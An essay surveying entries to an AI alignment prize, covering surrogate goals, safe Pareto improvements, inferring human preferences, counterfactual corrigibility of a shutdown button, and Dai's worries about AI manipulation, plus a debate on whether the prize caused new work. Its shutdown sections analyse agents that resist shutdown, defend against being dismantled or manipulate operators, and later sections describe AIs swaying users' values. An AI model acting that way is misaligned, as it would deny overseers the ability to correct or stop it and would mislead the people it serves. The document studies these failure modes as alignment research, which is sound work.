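If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the overseer's decision theory determines which boxes the agent takes. An evidential overseer gives one box a score of 900,000 and both boxes a score of 101,000. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its choice causes its score. A causal overseer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there gives one box 500,000 and both boxes 501,000, so any agent that wants a high score takes both.

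Designers who want to leave such judgments to the overseer should therefore have the overseer give the score before seeing any results. Oesterheld noted that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. When the overseer looks at both the action and the results, designers have to get both theories right.

### What an agent learns from results

The proof assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and makes a single decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers an agent that repeats whatever has worked best. Suppose this agent plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whether the agent takes one box or both. Taking one box pays about $900,000 on average and taking both pays about $101,000, so the agent learns to take one box, as evidential decision theory recommends, without using any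 decision theory.

This changes if the predictor knows only the agent's habits and cannot foresee its random experiments. While the agent usually takes one box, the million is always there, and occasionally taking both at random pays $1,001,000. The agent therefore learns to take both. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and taking only that box at random pays nothing, so the agent keeps taking both and gets $1,000 each time. Rewarding an agent for results therefore does not by itself determine which decision theory it will appear to follow. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues later studied how algorithms that learn a value for each action behave in such settings.

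Oesterheld's entry also included a post on futarchy, in which people bet on how well things will go under each policy, and the government adopts the one with the best forecast. Bets on rejected policies are cancelled. He pointed out that futarchy follows evidential decision theory by default. In Newcomb's problem, traders would price taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000, so the market would choose one box.

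That works well in Newcomb's problem but can lead to bad decisions elsewhere. Suppose a stadium always lowers a city's average income by 5, and traders know that the city tends to build stadiums only in a boom. Without a stadium, income would be 110 in a boom and 90 in a slump. The forecast is about 105 if the city builds and 90 if it doesn't, so the stadium appears to raise income by 15. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* uses a similar example, about a presidential election, to argue that someone who follows causal decision theory cannot use these markets to make decisions. A later essay, *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, credits Oesterheld with noticing the connection to evidential decision theory in 2017, but traces the point about correlation to a toy example from 2015.

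### Mennen's two posts

Two agents may also need to predict each other. If each does this by running a copy of the other, neither finishes, because every copy starts by running another copy. In one of his two winning posts, Alex Mennen suggests that an agent can make itself *legible*, or predictable, to others by committing to a weaker reasoning system.

This is plausible because a consistent system that can do arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a suitably stronger system can prove the consistency of a weaker one. An agent therefore cannot fully vouch for a partner that reasons exactly as it does, but it may be able to vouch for one that has agreed to use less powerful methods. By agreeing, the partner gives up some conclusions it could otherwise have reached. Mowshowitz and colleagues called the post a neat way of thinking about some problems in decision theory.

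Mennen's other post is about inferring the goals of simple agents. When a reader wondered whether an earlier conversation about working out the rules of checkers had influenced it, Mennen replied that he had thought of the idea at a summer programme in 2017. He first considered how to learn which concepts an agent has been trained to recognise, and later how to learn the rules of a game from an agent that plays it. Games are a convenient place to start because researchers know the rules, so they can check a method's results in a way they cannot check a guess about what a person wants.

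### Surrogate goals

An agent that can predict what others care about can also threaten those things. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests giving an agent an extra goal that does not matter to anyone, so that others will threaten that goal instead. His example is someone who cares about money and even more about staying alive. She changes her goals so that she also desperately wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

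Baumann thought the method was more realistic for AI systems than for people, who cannot easily choose what to care about. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a research page from Baumann's institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Yudkowsky had independently considered something similar.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a business example. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore has his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements.

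Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, and that the advertisements would do $500 of damage. Alice always carries out her threat if the agent refuses.

| What the agent does | Alice | Bob, threatened with advertisements | Bob, threatened with burned money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in | +$200 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Refuses | −$100 | −$500 | $0 |

If the agent gives in 70% of the time and otherwise wrongly assumes Alice is bluffing, she gains $110 on average from either threat. Bob loses $290 on average if she threatens advertisements and $140 if she threatens to burn money. The change therefore makes Bob better off, and Alice has no reason to resist it.

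### How the scheme can fail

This depends on the agent taking both threats equally seriously. If it gave in to burning threats only half the time, they would be worth just $50 to Alice, and she would go back to advertisements. If it gave in 80% of the time, Alice would gain $140 from each threat and might make more of them. Baumann wanted surrogate goals to leave the value of a threat unchanged, partly because others might have a reason to punish an agent that made threats less profitable. But the balance can shift over time, for instance if platinum becomes cheaper and the sphere easier to make.

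Alice may also ignore the surrogate goal because she has not heard of it or does not believe in it. Bob then loses $290, as he would have without the scheme. Even if she believes in it, she may still choose advertisements, since she gains the same from either threat. Bob could have the agent give in to advertising threats slightly less often, say 69% of the time. Those threats would then be worth $107 to her, so she would prefer the threat to burn money. But if she ignored the surrogate goal, Bob's average loss would rise to $293.

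It is hard to convince a potential blackmailer that the surrogate goal is real, because an agent that really cares about the goal has a reason to keep it secret. Anyone who knows about the goal can use it for blackmail. Baumann therefore suggested announcing the change beforehand, or building the goal into an AI from the start. He also hoped that AI systems might one day verify each other's goals by simulation.

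He described several other ways the scheme could go wrong:

- A blackmailer who wants to apply more pressure may threaten both goals at once. Baumann preferred a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that a blackmailer could threaten to make a larger sphere instead.
- The new goal may distort ordinary behaviour. An agent that hates burned money might neglect its work to prevent fires in banks. The goal could stay inactive until someone makes a threat, but the agent would then have to tell threats from offers of trade.
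- Several people may share the original goal. A threat to kill a woman also puts pressure on her relatives. If they all choose different surrogate goals, a threat against one of these moves only one person, and the blackmailer may prefer the death threat.
- The agent now has a reason to protect its surrogate goal with another surrogate goal, or to delete it. Yudkowsky thought this defeated the idea. Baumann thought the agent could commit itself to making no further changes, though he was not sure how to implement such a commitment.

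Baumann's follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, added private information to the list. Bob can match the two threats only if he knows roughly how attractive each is to Alice, and he usually doesn't.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022 as *safe Pareto improvements*. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the players would have played the original game, so they do not have to agree on a forecast of that play.

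*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so nobody expects a concession.

| First player, second player | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
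|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players might agree to toss a coin to decide who dares, which would give each an average of 3. But if each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 and will refuse the coin toss.

Instead, they write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and commit themselves to actions that produce the new payoffs. If the papers read "dare, swerve", the second player really concedes and the first player pays back 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both papers read "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2. Without the chance of a crash, writing "dare" would be safe and the players would have less reason to write "swerve".

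Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so in both games a player should dare only if the other player's chance of daring is below one in six. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players will choose the same way on paper as they would have in the original game. That assumption is reasonable for agents that maximise expected utility, but people might be more reckless when they lose 2 instead of 9 in a crash.

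Surrogate goals work similarly, because the threat to burn money keeps the structure of the original conflict while removing most of the harm. They also need no payments or joint contract, but the other side still has to believe they are real.

Other researchers have varied the commitments. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), players choose computer programs to act for them, and the programs can renegotiate when they would otherwise reach an outcome that is bad for both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) deals with commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) is about deciding which of two games other people should play, and when one is better however they would play them.

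Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract that depends on what they write. They proved that with such an outsider, a safe improvement exists in essentially every game except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. In randomly generated games, their methods found improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Payments helped most. But such games may not resemble real disputes, and two sides that could make binding agreements and trust each other to pay would already have avoided many conflicts.

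### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. They compared a prompt that explained the idea, extra training on examples, and a three-step procedure. In this procedure, the model checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version, each in a separate request. In a variant of this procedure, they also trained the model to do the rewriting.

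The researchers separated the steps because a model with information that no real harm will follow may be less likely to give in. If it gave in less, Alice would go back to advertisements, as the business example shows. The three-step procedure and the extra training matched responses about equally well, and both did much better than the prompt alone. The procedure also had the fewest side effects, because it passes scenarios without a threat to burn money to the model unchanged.

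All the extra training used GPT-3.5, which was several generations old when the paper appeared in April 2026, so newer models might follow the prompt more closely. The models could only give in or refuse. The scenarios measured how the threatened agent responds, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to it.

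## Human values and human correction

Many of the earlier designs rely on people to tell an AI when it is wrong. Everitt and Hutter wanted people to keep correcting the reward predictor, and Kosoy's agent asks an adviser before it risks a trap. Stuart Armstrong, Ryan Carey, Wei Dai and Alex Zhu won awards for work on human values and how people correct AIs. People may have no settled values to report, an AI may have reasons to avoid correction, and the people who correct it may themselves be confused or manipulated.

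### Two opposite explanations of one breakfast

Armstrong's round 2 paper proved that an AI cannot learn what people want just by watching what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the published version by Mindermann and Armstrong, explains why.

The paper describes a person as a pair, a reward function R (what the person wants) and a planner p (how the person turns wants into actions). An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). If Ann always eats bacon for breakfast when she could have porridge, at least three pairs explain her behavior.

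| What Ann wants | How she plans | What she eats |
|---|---|---|
| Bacon is worth 1, porridge 0 | She picks what is worth most to her | Bacon |
| Bacon is worth −1, porridge 0 | She picks what is worth least to her | Bacon |
| Everything is worth 0 | She always picks bacon | Bacon |

An opposite like the one in the second row exists for any person. Let p′ be a planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p would, so that p′(R) = p(−R). Then p′(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (p′, −R) predict the same action in every situation. Watching Ann for longer, or in more places, cannot show which pair is right. But an AI would cook bacon for her if it believed the first row and hide the bacon if it believed the second.

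Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. The rule does not help here, because reversing a sign adds almost nothing to the length of a description. An accurate account of Ann is also probably more complicated than one in which she always does what she wants, because it has to describe her wants and, separately, all her biases.

The observer therefore has to assume which behaviour counts as a mistake. Kosoy's requirement that her adviser be sane is one such assumption. Armstrong was hopeful because people largely agree about what counts as a mistake. In the comments on his winning post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he noted that almost everyone considers it a bias, not a preference, when an irrelevant number sways someone's estimate. Almost everyone also agrees that people are less rational when drunk.

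Shared assumptions work worst for the people who are least like everyone else. A commenter asked whether the AI would recognise that John, who chooses at random between sleeping, collecting flowers and killing cats, has no values. Armstrong replied that it would project ordinary human values onto him and probably settle on something like "crazy basic human".

### Armstrong's adequate answer

Armstrong's post addresses the problem that remains once an AI can tell preferences from mistakes. A person's values conflict, change over time and don't cover questions the person has never considered, but the AI still needs a single reward function to act on.

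He thought people had tried to do this too elegantly. Some had proposed a complete theory that ignores most of what people care about, such as the view that only pleasure matters. Others had analysed one small problem in great depth. He wanted a complete answer that was merely adequate. An adequate answer would not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and any value the person holds strongly would strongly influence the result unless their other values point strongly the other way. Aiming only for adequacy let him make arbitrary choices and improve them later.

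In his scheme, the AI collects statements the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon". It gives each statement *v* a weight w(v) for how strongly the person holds it, and an endorsement e(v, R) for how far it approves or disapproves of a reward R. In simplified form, the combined reward is

Σ over R of max(0, Σ over v of w(v) × e(v, R)) × R

Suppose Ann holds "I like eating bacon" with a weight of 0.6 and "I want to keep slim" with a weight of 0.5. She also holds "I'm not worried about my weight" at 0.2, which counts against the reward for slimness and lowers its weight to 0.3. Eating bacon every day scores 0.6 and never eating it scores 0.3. If bacon at weekends gives her 70% of the pleasure and 80% of the slimness, it scores 0.66, so the AI recommends that.

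If she held the last statement at 0.7 instead, slimness would count for 0. The formula doesn't go below 0 because not caring about one's weight doesn't mean wanting to be fat.

Armstrong then adds liposuction, which in his example costs nothing and lets Ann eat all the bacon she likes and stay slim. It scores 0.9, but she has never thought about it. She will oppose it if the first description she reads begins "lazy people can cheat by", and favour it if that description begins "efficient people can optimise by". Because her values are under-defined, an AI that chose the description would determine her opinion.

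Armstrong's AI instead averages over possible futures in which Ann forms a view without undue influence from the AI. If she would oppose liposuction with a weight of 0.8 in half of these futures and not mind it in the rest, avoiding it gets an average weight of 0.4. Weekend bacon without surgery then scores 1.06, which is higher than 0.9.

The same averaging deals with some moral errors. If Ann wants to be slim only because she expects it to make her happy, the AI can work out how she would react to being slim and no happier, and shift the weight from slimness to happiness. It can also predict what she would do if she learned that one of her values rests on a false belief. Armstrong imagines someone who eats pigs and rejects liposuction, believing that humans have souls and pigs do not. Without that belief, the person might give up pork, accept liposuction, or keep both habits and call them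 natural.

All this depends on which futures count as free of undue influence. Armstrong called the definition vitally important and left it open. A later reply on LessWrong, *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, explains part of the difficulty. The longer people live among AIs, the harder it is to work out what they would have valued without AIs, and a change that corrupts values according to one ethical system can count as an improvement in another.

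### Values about values

People also have opinions about their own values, and these can form loops. Suppose Ann gives "live for today" a weight of 0.5 and "plan for old age" a weight of 0.4, and holding either one means fully disapproving of the other. Armstrong puts the statements in some order and adjusts each weight only for the statements before it, with 0 as the minimum. If "live for today" comes first, it keeps its 0.5 and "plan for old age" falls to 0. If it comes second, it falls to 0.1 and "plan for old age" keeps its 0.4. He then averages over all the orders, which gives 0.3 for "live for today" and 0.2 for "plan for old age". He also lets people's values modify some parts of the method itself.

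Some values do not fit the scheme. A person who wants a perfectly simple moral theory may consider one that is 99.99% simple a failure, so a compromise wouldn't satisfy that wish even partly. Someone else may want the AI's answer to match the values she ends up with. If the AI expects her to end up at either 0 or 1 on some value, with equal probability, it uses 0.5 and is wrong in both cases, so it has a reason to push her towards 0.5. Many people would also reject any answer because they dislike being told what they want.

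One reader gave up partway through because he could not tell why Armstrong had made so many specific choices. Armstrong promised to make the post clearer but said that not all the choices had deep justifications. That is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but only the second half of his definition of adequacy follows from the formula. The formula does not rule out a disastrous outcome, and the example shows how much the result can depend on a few estimated weights.

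Armstrong expanded the post into a research agenda in June 2019. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes a scheme in which the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, and people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the preferences. A commenter on another 2019 post of his, *A theory of human values*, objected to letting each person's own opinions about values determine the result. The commenter argued that most people have not thought carefully about how to settle moral questions, so the scheme could fix their values permanently before anyone knows how to do it well.

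Armstrong's later work was about what happens when the concepts used to define a goal no longer fit the world. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compared this to physicists giving up the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. They had to extend their ether-based results to a new framework rather than discard them all. An AI would have to do the same with such a goal.

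### The shutdown button

If an AI might be pursuing the wrong values, its operators need to be able to shut it down. An AI rewarded for making chairs has a reason to prevent shutdown, because it can't make chairs once it is off. If its designers make shutdown more rewarding than making chairs, it has a reason to shut itself down.

Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah, another AI researcher, had suggested a way round this, which people call *counterfactual corrigibility*. The agent evaluates each policy π twice, once as if something outside its control had set the button to "pressed" and once as if it had set the button to "unpressed":

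score(π) = a × E[U₁ | button set to pressed, π] + (1 − a) × E[U₂ | button set to unpressed, π]

U₁ penalises the agent for failing to shut down, and U₂ counts chairs. The weight *a* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Since the agent can't change the weights, it gains nothing by hiding the button, pressing it or talking its operator out of pressing it. It still has a reason to watch the button, so it can do the right thing whether or not it is pressed.

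Carey's entry, *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, starts with two flaws in this design, both of which arise because the agent ignores evidence about the button.

He calls the first flaw *bad bets*. Suppose the button switches the agent from making chairs to making tables, which needs the same resources. A person puts a finger on the button, which in past experience has led to a press 99% of the time. Someone offers the agent a coupon that pays $1 if nobody presses the button. The coupon is worth about one cent, but an agent with *a* set to one half will pay up to 50 cents for it. Others could take the agent's resources by repeatedly offering it such bets.

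The other flaw is that the agent *defends against backstops*, such as its operator taking it apart if the shutdown button fails. Even when the operator's finger is already on the button, the agent gives half its weight to the case where the button jams and its job is still to make chairs. Being dismantled would be a great loss in that case, so the agent spends resources on protecting itself.

Carey's remedy for both is to let the agent learn. The agent considers combinations of the person's action and the button's state, and weights them by their probability under a reference policy it cannot change. Once the finger is on the button, the unpressed case gets only 1% of the weight. The coupon is then worth a cent to the agent, so the agent has little reason to resist being dismantled.

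But this creates the third problem, *overconfidence*. If the agent's model of the world is wrong, the agent may become certain that nobody will press the button. It then gives the pressed case no weight and will resist shutdown. Carey considered this fatal, since a shutdown button is there for an AI that has gone wrong. He therefore combined the two designs so that the agent can learn that shutdown is certain but never that it is impossible:

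mixed score = a × (score if pressed) + (1 − a) × (score with learned weights)

The table compares the designs for an agent that initially assigns a 50% probability to the person reaching for the button, with *a* set to 0.1 in the mixed design.

| Design | Most it pays for the coupon, finger on button | Weight on "unpressed", finger on button | Weight on "pressed" when wrongly certain of no press |
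|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of one half | 50 cents | 50% | 50% |
| Learned weights | 1 cent | 1% | 0% |
| Mixed | 0.9 cents | 0.9% | 10% |

The mixed agent still makes some bad bets. Even when it is rightly certain that nobody will press the button, it will pay up to ten cents for a coupon that pays $1 only if someone does. Carey suspected that no design could avoid this, because an agent that always cares about the button being pressed must sometimes care more than the evidence justifies. These bets matter little if shutting down is easy and needs few resources, but in a dangerous and changeable world the agent might use many resources to make sure its button works. He therefore recommended the minimum weight for shutdown but not for a switch to another demanding job, such as making tables.

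Carey listed other gaps too. The agent needs a causal model that includes the button, and a powerful AI might not represent the world that way. The agent might also become too curious. If looking at the button left some doubt, it could take the person apart and interrogate them to become slightly more certain. He expected people to find more problems.

Other researchers have since found general reasons for this pattern. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems showing that agents that meet seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. The theorems leave room for a solution, and Thornley presents them as a guide to which conditions it has to give up. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* deals with another approach based on counterfactuals. Its author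 still thought the approach might work for a stop button but conceded that another LessWrong user had raised a strong objection to using it for anything more.

Carey continued to work on causal models of AI systems' incentives, partly because of conversations with Everitt in 2019. His Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), ends by discussing where such models succeed and fail as a way to think about AI safety.

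### Zhu's messiah

A working button only helps if people use it well. Zhu had raised this concern in round 2. His winning post *Reframing misaligned AGI's* is about an AI that means well but misunderstands people. In another post that spring, he imagined a superintelligent messiah who sincerely wants to help his followers and has their complete trust. They might follow him into a life of bliss before they thought to do anything about animal suffering. Zhu thought an obedient AI would probably improve people's lives and avoid killing them, but that they could still waste most of what the future might offer. One critic replied that this had little to do with AI, because people could make the same mistakes with any powerful technology. Another persuaded Zhu to drop his claim that the AI would want people to agree with everything it did, and to consider limiting its power more seriously.

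### Dai's argument about human safety

Dai made the general case in two short posts in December 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. His argument has four premises:

1. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and on inputs that someone has designed to fool them.
2. People also formed their values in a narrow range of situations, so their judgment probably fails in similar ways outside it.
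3. AI will put people in such situations. Even an aligned AI may give them new powers faster than their morality can adapt, or find arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive while sincerely trying to help. AIs with other owners may manipulate them on purpose.
4. An AI that defers to people will keep following their judgment after it has failed.

An AI can therefore be aligned with its user and still do great harm. Dai thought manipulation would be easier than defence. An AI can easily check whether its target has accepted a new belief, but teaching an AI to distinguish manipulation from useful information is much harder. People who think their values are simple can tell their AI to block every outside message that might change those values, but people who are unsure of their values cannot do this without giving up the chance to learn.

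Most of the replies were about the second premise. One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong, since those values are the standard. Dai had no formal answer, but he thought some values are more arbitrary than others. A value someone learned as a child, or can justify philosophically, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He thought random reactions to very unfamiliar situations were more like the cosmic ray case.

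Another commenter pointed out that people can reason explicitly, notice that a situation is strange and distrust their first reaction. This has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but he took cults and Nazism as evidence that the check can fail even when the manipulators are only human.

Slepnev disagreed, because he considered reflection the dangerous part and gut feeling the safeguard. A person may adopt a grand theory that calls for killing a whole class of people, but still feel that doing so is wrong. Dai replied with the case of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if the game is saved first or if identical creatures live in another copy. People have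 no experience of such questions to inform their gut feelings, and never shutting the game down could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai later decided that reflection and gut feeling should each serve as a safety check on the other.

A reader responded to the third premise by suggesting that manipulation was just one of many harmful things competing AIs might do, and that avoiding the competition mattered more. Dai thought AIs might learn to cooperate or even merge, but on terms that would favour whoever was stronger beforehand. By his argument, people with complex and uncertain values would not be the stronger side.

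Christiano answered the fourth premise by arguing that an AI could defer to idealised people, who have time to think in a safe environment, rather than to people as they are. He agreed that human judgment could go wrong but considered this a different problem from building an AI that tries to help, and he thought his time was better spent on the latter. Others hoped to train the people who supervise AI, or to leave the problem to more capable future AI systems. Dai doubted that training could reliably keep a small group with so much power from being corrupted.

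### Idealised people and the cost of relying on them

Dai had proposed that an AI's final goal refer to what idealised people, similar to Christiano's, would conclude after long reflection. One example of such a person was a computer copy of a human brain in a familiar virtual environment, with other people for company. Since nobody could run such people at first, the AI would learn from real people until it could work out the answer itself.

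A commenter objected that people sometimes need an experience before they can judge it. The journalist Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate people until he underwent it. Dai replied that idealised people could choose to have any experience once they were ready for it, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

A greater difficulty is that this design conflicts with Carey's aim. Dai wanted the AI to resist any attempt by real people to change its final goal, because those people might already be corrupted in a way the AI could not detect. But if the designers described the idealised people wrongly, the AI would resist the correction it needed. Carey's agent has the opposite weakness, because it always gives some weight to shutting down, even if the person at the button has been manipulated. Neither entry offers a way for an AI to tell a sensible correction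 from a corrupted one.

Dai's third idea was that the choice of alignment method could speed up the wrong kinds of progress. He gave the example of an aligned AI that is excellent at designing nuclear weapons and only slightly better than people at everything else. If several countries had such an AI, each could get exactly what it asked for, but the world would be more dangerous. He worried that some alignment methods would similarly speed up technology more than philosophy, where progress is harder to define.

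He returned to these questions in *Morality is Scary* (2021) and *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), both listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. *Morality is Scary* argues that for most people morality has more to do with competing for status than with careful reflection, and that this makes it riskier to build an AI that extends their existing values. By February 2026, LessWrong had also listed Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* and *How AI Manipulates* there. Both are about how existing chatbots influence their users.

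## Whether the prize produced work that would not otherwise exist

Several winning entries led to years of further research, so at least some of the money went to useful work. It is harder to establish whether any of this was *counterfactual work*, meaning work that nobody would have done, or not so soon, without the prize.

A prize can aim to produce work that would not otherwise exist, to pay people for good work whatever made them do it, or to bring good work more readers and its writers more respect. The best choice of winner can depend on the aim. Suppose a short post is worth 1 and had a 30% chance of appearing without a prize, while a long paper is worth 10 and had a 95% chance. If the prize makes both certain to appear, it adds 0.7 on average through the post and 0.5 through the paper. A funder who wants to cause new work should therefore prefer the post, although the paper is the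 better choice for rewarding good work or drawing attention to it.

### What the organisers asked for

In their first announcement, Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote that the prize was meant to "encourage more and better work" on alignment. When they named the winners of round 2, they thanked everyone else who had entered and told them "your participation is the whole point" (Mowshowitz and Slepnev 2018). Both remarks suggest they mainly wanted to prompt new work.

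The prize's rules did little to favour work that would not otherwise exist. The date limits applied only to publication, so an author could have started an entry years earlier. The organisers announced round 3 in April but accepted posts from January, which nobody could have written in response to that round.

Much of the money also came too late to prompt the work it rewarded. The organisers paid $25,000 more than they had announced, and participants could only hope for an increase. The extra money might have attracted more people to the next round, but the number of entries fell slightly after the organisers tripled the first pool. The last $10,000 of the increase came in round 4, the final round, so it could not attract later entrants.

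### The dispute of April 2018

After Everitt and Hutter won in round 2, a reader questioned the choice in the comments on the results. He told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that if the goal was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened, he did not see the point of rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way and merely happened to come out during the contest.

Christiano, who put up the money, instead wanted a world in which good alignment work reliably gets funding and the people who do it have plenty of money. He did not think that paying only for work that would not otherwise exist would bring that world closer, because he would just keep some money that would otherwise have gone to a researcher. He also expected bad effects even from a policy that excluded only work that would obviously have been done anyway. Every winner would have to make it look at least plausible that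 the prize had made a difference, and it would become very hard to find out whether it had. He thought there was already too much implicit pressure of this kind, and one commenter agreed on reflection that it was bad for motivation.

Another commenter compared the problem to training a forecaster. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The commenter advised maximising the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and monitoring calibration without optimising for it.

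Judges who rewarded only work that would not otherwise exist might pick a weak post by someone who would otherwise have written nothing. Similarly, rewarding forecasters for calibration alone can favor one with a worse overall score. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing beyond the average rate, and her average log score is −0.69. A second forecaster says 90% on half the days, when it rains 80% of the time, and 10% on the others, when it rains 20% of the time. He is overconfident, but his average score is better, at −0.54.

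The comparison is a helpful warning, but the two cases differ in one respect. The second forecaster could raise his log score further by correcting his overconfidence, so the score already gives him a reason to become calibrated. A paper does not become more useful because a prize caused it, so judges who reward usefulness have no assurance that they will also get more work that would not otherwise exist.

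Another argument was that if the prize was meant to make useful work on AI safety more prestigious, enough people had to trust the judges to choose mainly by usefulness, but it did not matter whether the prize had motivated the winners. Someone else thought an ideal prize would select work that was useful and would not have been done without the prize. He thought it was worth spending an hour or two looking for a way to do this, but said the judges should reward quality alone if they could not find one without strange side effects.

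The original reader accepted that borderline cases were difficult but thought this paper was clearly on the wrong side of the line. An organiser replied that the rules contained no such line and asked the reader how he would phrase one, but he did not want a written rule at all.

### How well the arguments hold up

Everitt's paper was very probably already under way when the round opened, and nobody in the discussion denied this. The round lasted about 11 weeks, and Everitt later said his work on the subject had taken several years.

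A work's start date is a poor guide to whether the prize caused it. A rule excluding anything begun before the round opened would have ruled out Everitt and Hutter's paper and probably *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Garrabrant had an earlier version of *Goodhart Taxonomy* online and part of a new one in his drafts, yet he gave some of the best evidence that the prize made a difference. The rule would still have admitted a paper that a salaried researcher began during the round and would have written anyway.

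Christiano's prediction about exaggeration is plausible for the same reason. Garrabrant could tell the judges about his earlier post without hurting his chances because they were rewarding quality. If they had paid for work that would not otherwise exist, he would have had a reason not to mention his drafts, and his later statement about the prize's effect would be much weaker evidence.

His argument about reliable funding is harder to apply to this prize. People change their plans for a year or more only if they expect the funding to continue, and the organisers had promised further prizes only if the first one succeeded. They announced one round at a time and stopped after 14 months. The 14 winners received an average of about $4,300 each over that period, which was not enough to live on.

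After the prize closed, one commenter defended it along similar lines. He agreed that paying established researchers for work they would have done anyway was, by itself, a waste of money, but he thought the purpose was to change incentives over a longer period. If a few people produce most of the best research, he argued, they will win at first, and newcomers will work to catch up once they see that the money is steady. He thought newcomers could be expected to beat the best existing work within six months only if alignment were fairly easy and many people could contribute, and that it might take more than a year of prizes. If so, the contest ended too soon to show the effect, and its record is weak evidence for or against his view.

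What happened to Everitt and Hutter's paper gives some support to the argument about standing. A reader who sent detailed notes on it said he had made them "as I read the winner", so the award seems to have led him to the paper, or at least to the place where he posted his comments. Everitt and Hutter's June revision then dealt with several of his points, so the prize may have improved the second draft even if it had no part in the first. Everitt also told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that winning was really inspiring and that recognition mattered more than the money. He attributed this view to Maxwell, though Maxwell had been praising thoughtful comments.

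### What the winners said

After round 1, a reader called alexei asked Mowshowitz and Slepnev whether the winners would have written their pieces anyway, and how far the money had motivated them. Garrabrant answered that without the prize he would probably not have finished *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which had been 20% written in his drafts folder for months. He added that writing it had started him writing publicly and led to his other posts since then.

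This is strong testimony for a self-report. Garrabrant had already thanked Mowshowitz and Slepnev, when he entered, for motivating him to write a post he had been putting off. The timing also fits, because he published the draft on 30 December, the day before the deadline, after leaving it unfinished for months. His claim about the later posts is less certain, because a new version of LessWrong was getting under way in the same months and may also have encouraged him to write there.

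After the prize had closed, when she could no longer gain from it directly, Kosoy said that without it she would probably have written her research agenda much later or not at all. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, partly for good reasons and partly as a matter of personal motivation, but such an essay seemed suitable for this contest. In hindsight, she thought writing it had been worth the time regardless of the prize. Her other two winning entries support her account, since both consisted largely of proofs and the agenda contained no new ones.

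Turner's account suggests that his work on whitelisting would have existed without the prize. He had the core idea within an hour of starting to think about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He developed it for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and extended it for his final project in a statistics course. He worked on it for perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months. He considered it his secret research and thought about it on walks, in the shower and when he was bored in class.

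Demski's criticism prompted his second post. He worked out the main idea in about five hours on a flight from Amsterdam to Portland, then spent three hours making it more formal and five on presentation. An application, a course and Demski's criticism are enough to explain why he produced the two posts. The prize may have given him another reason to write them up, but he did not say so.

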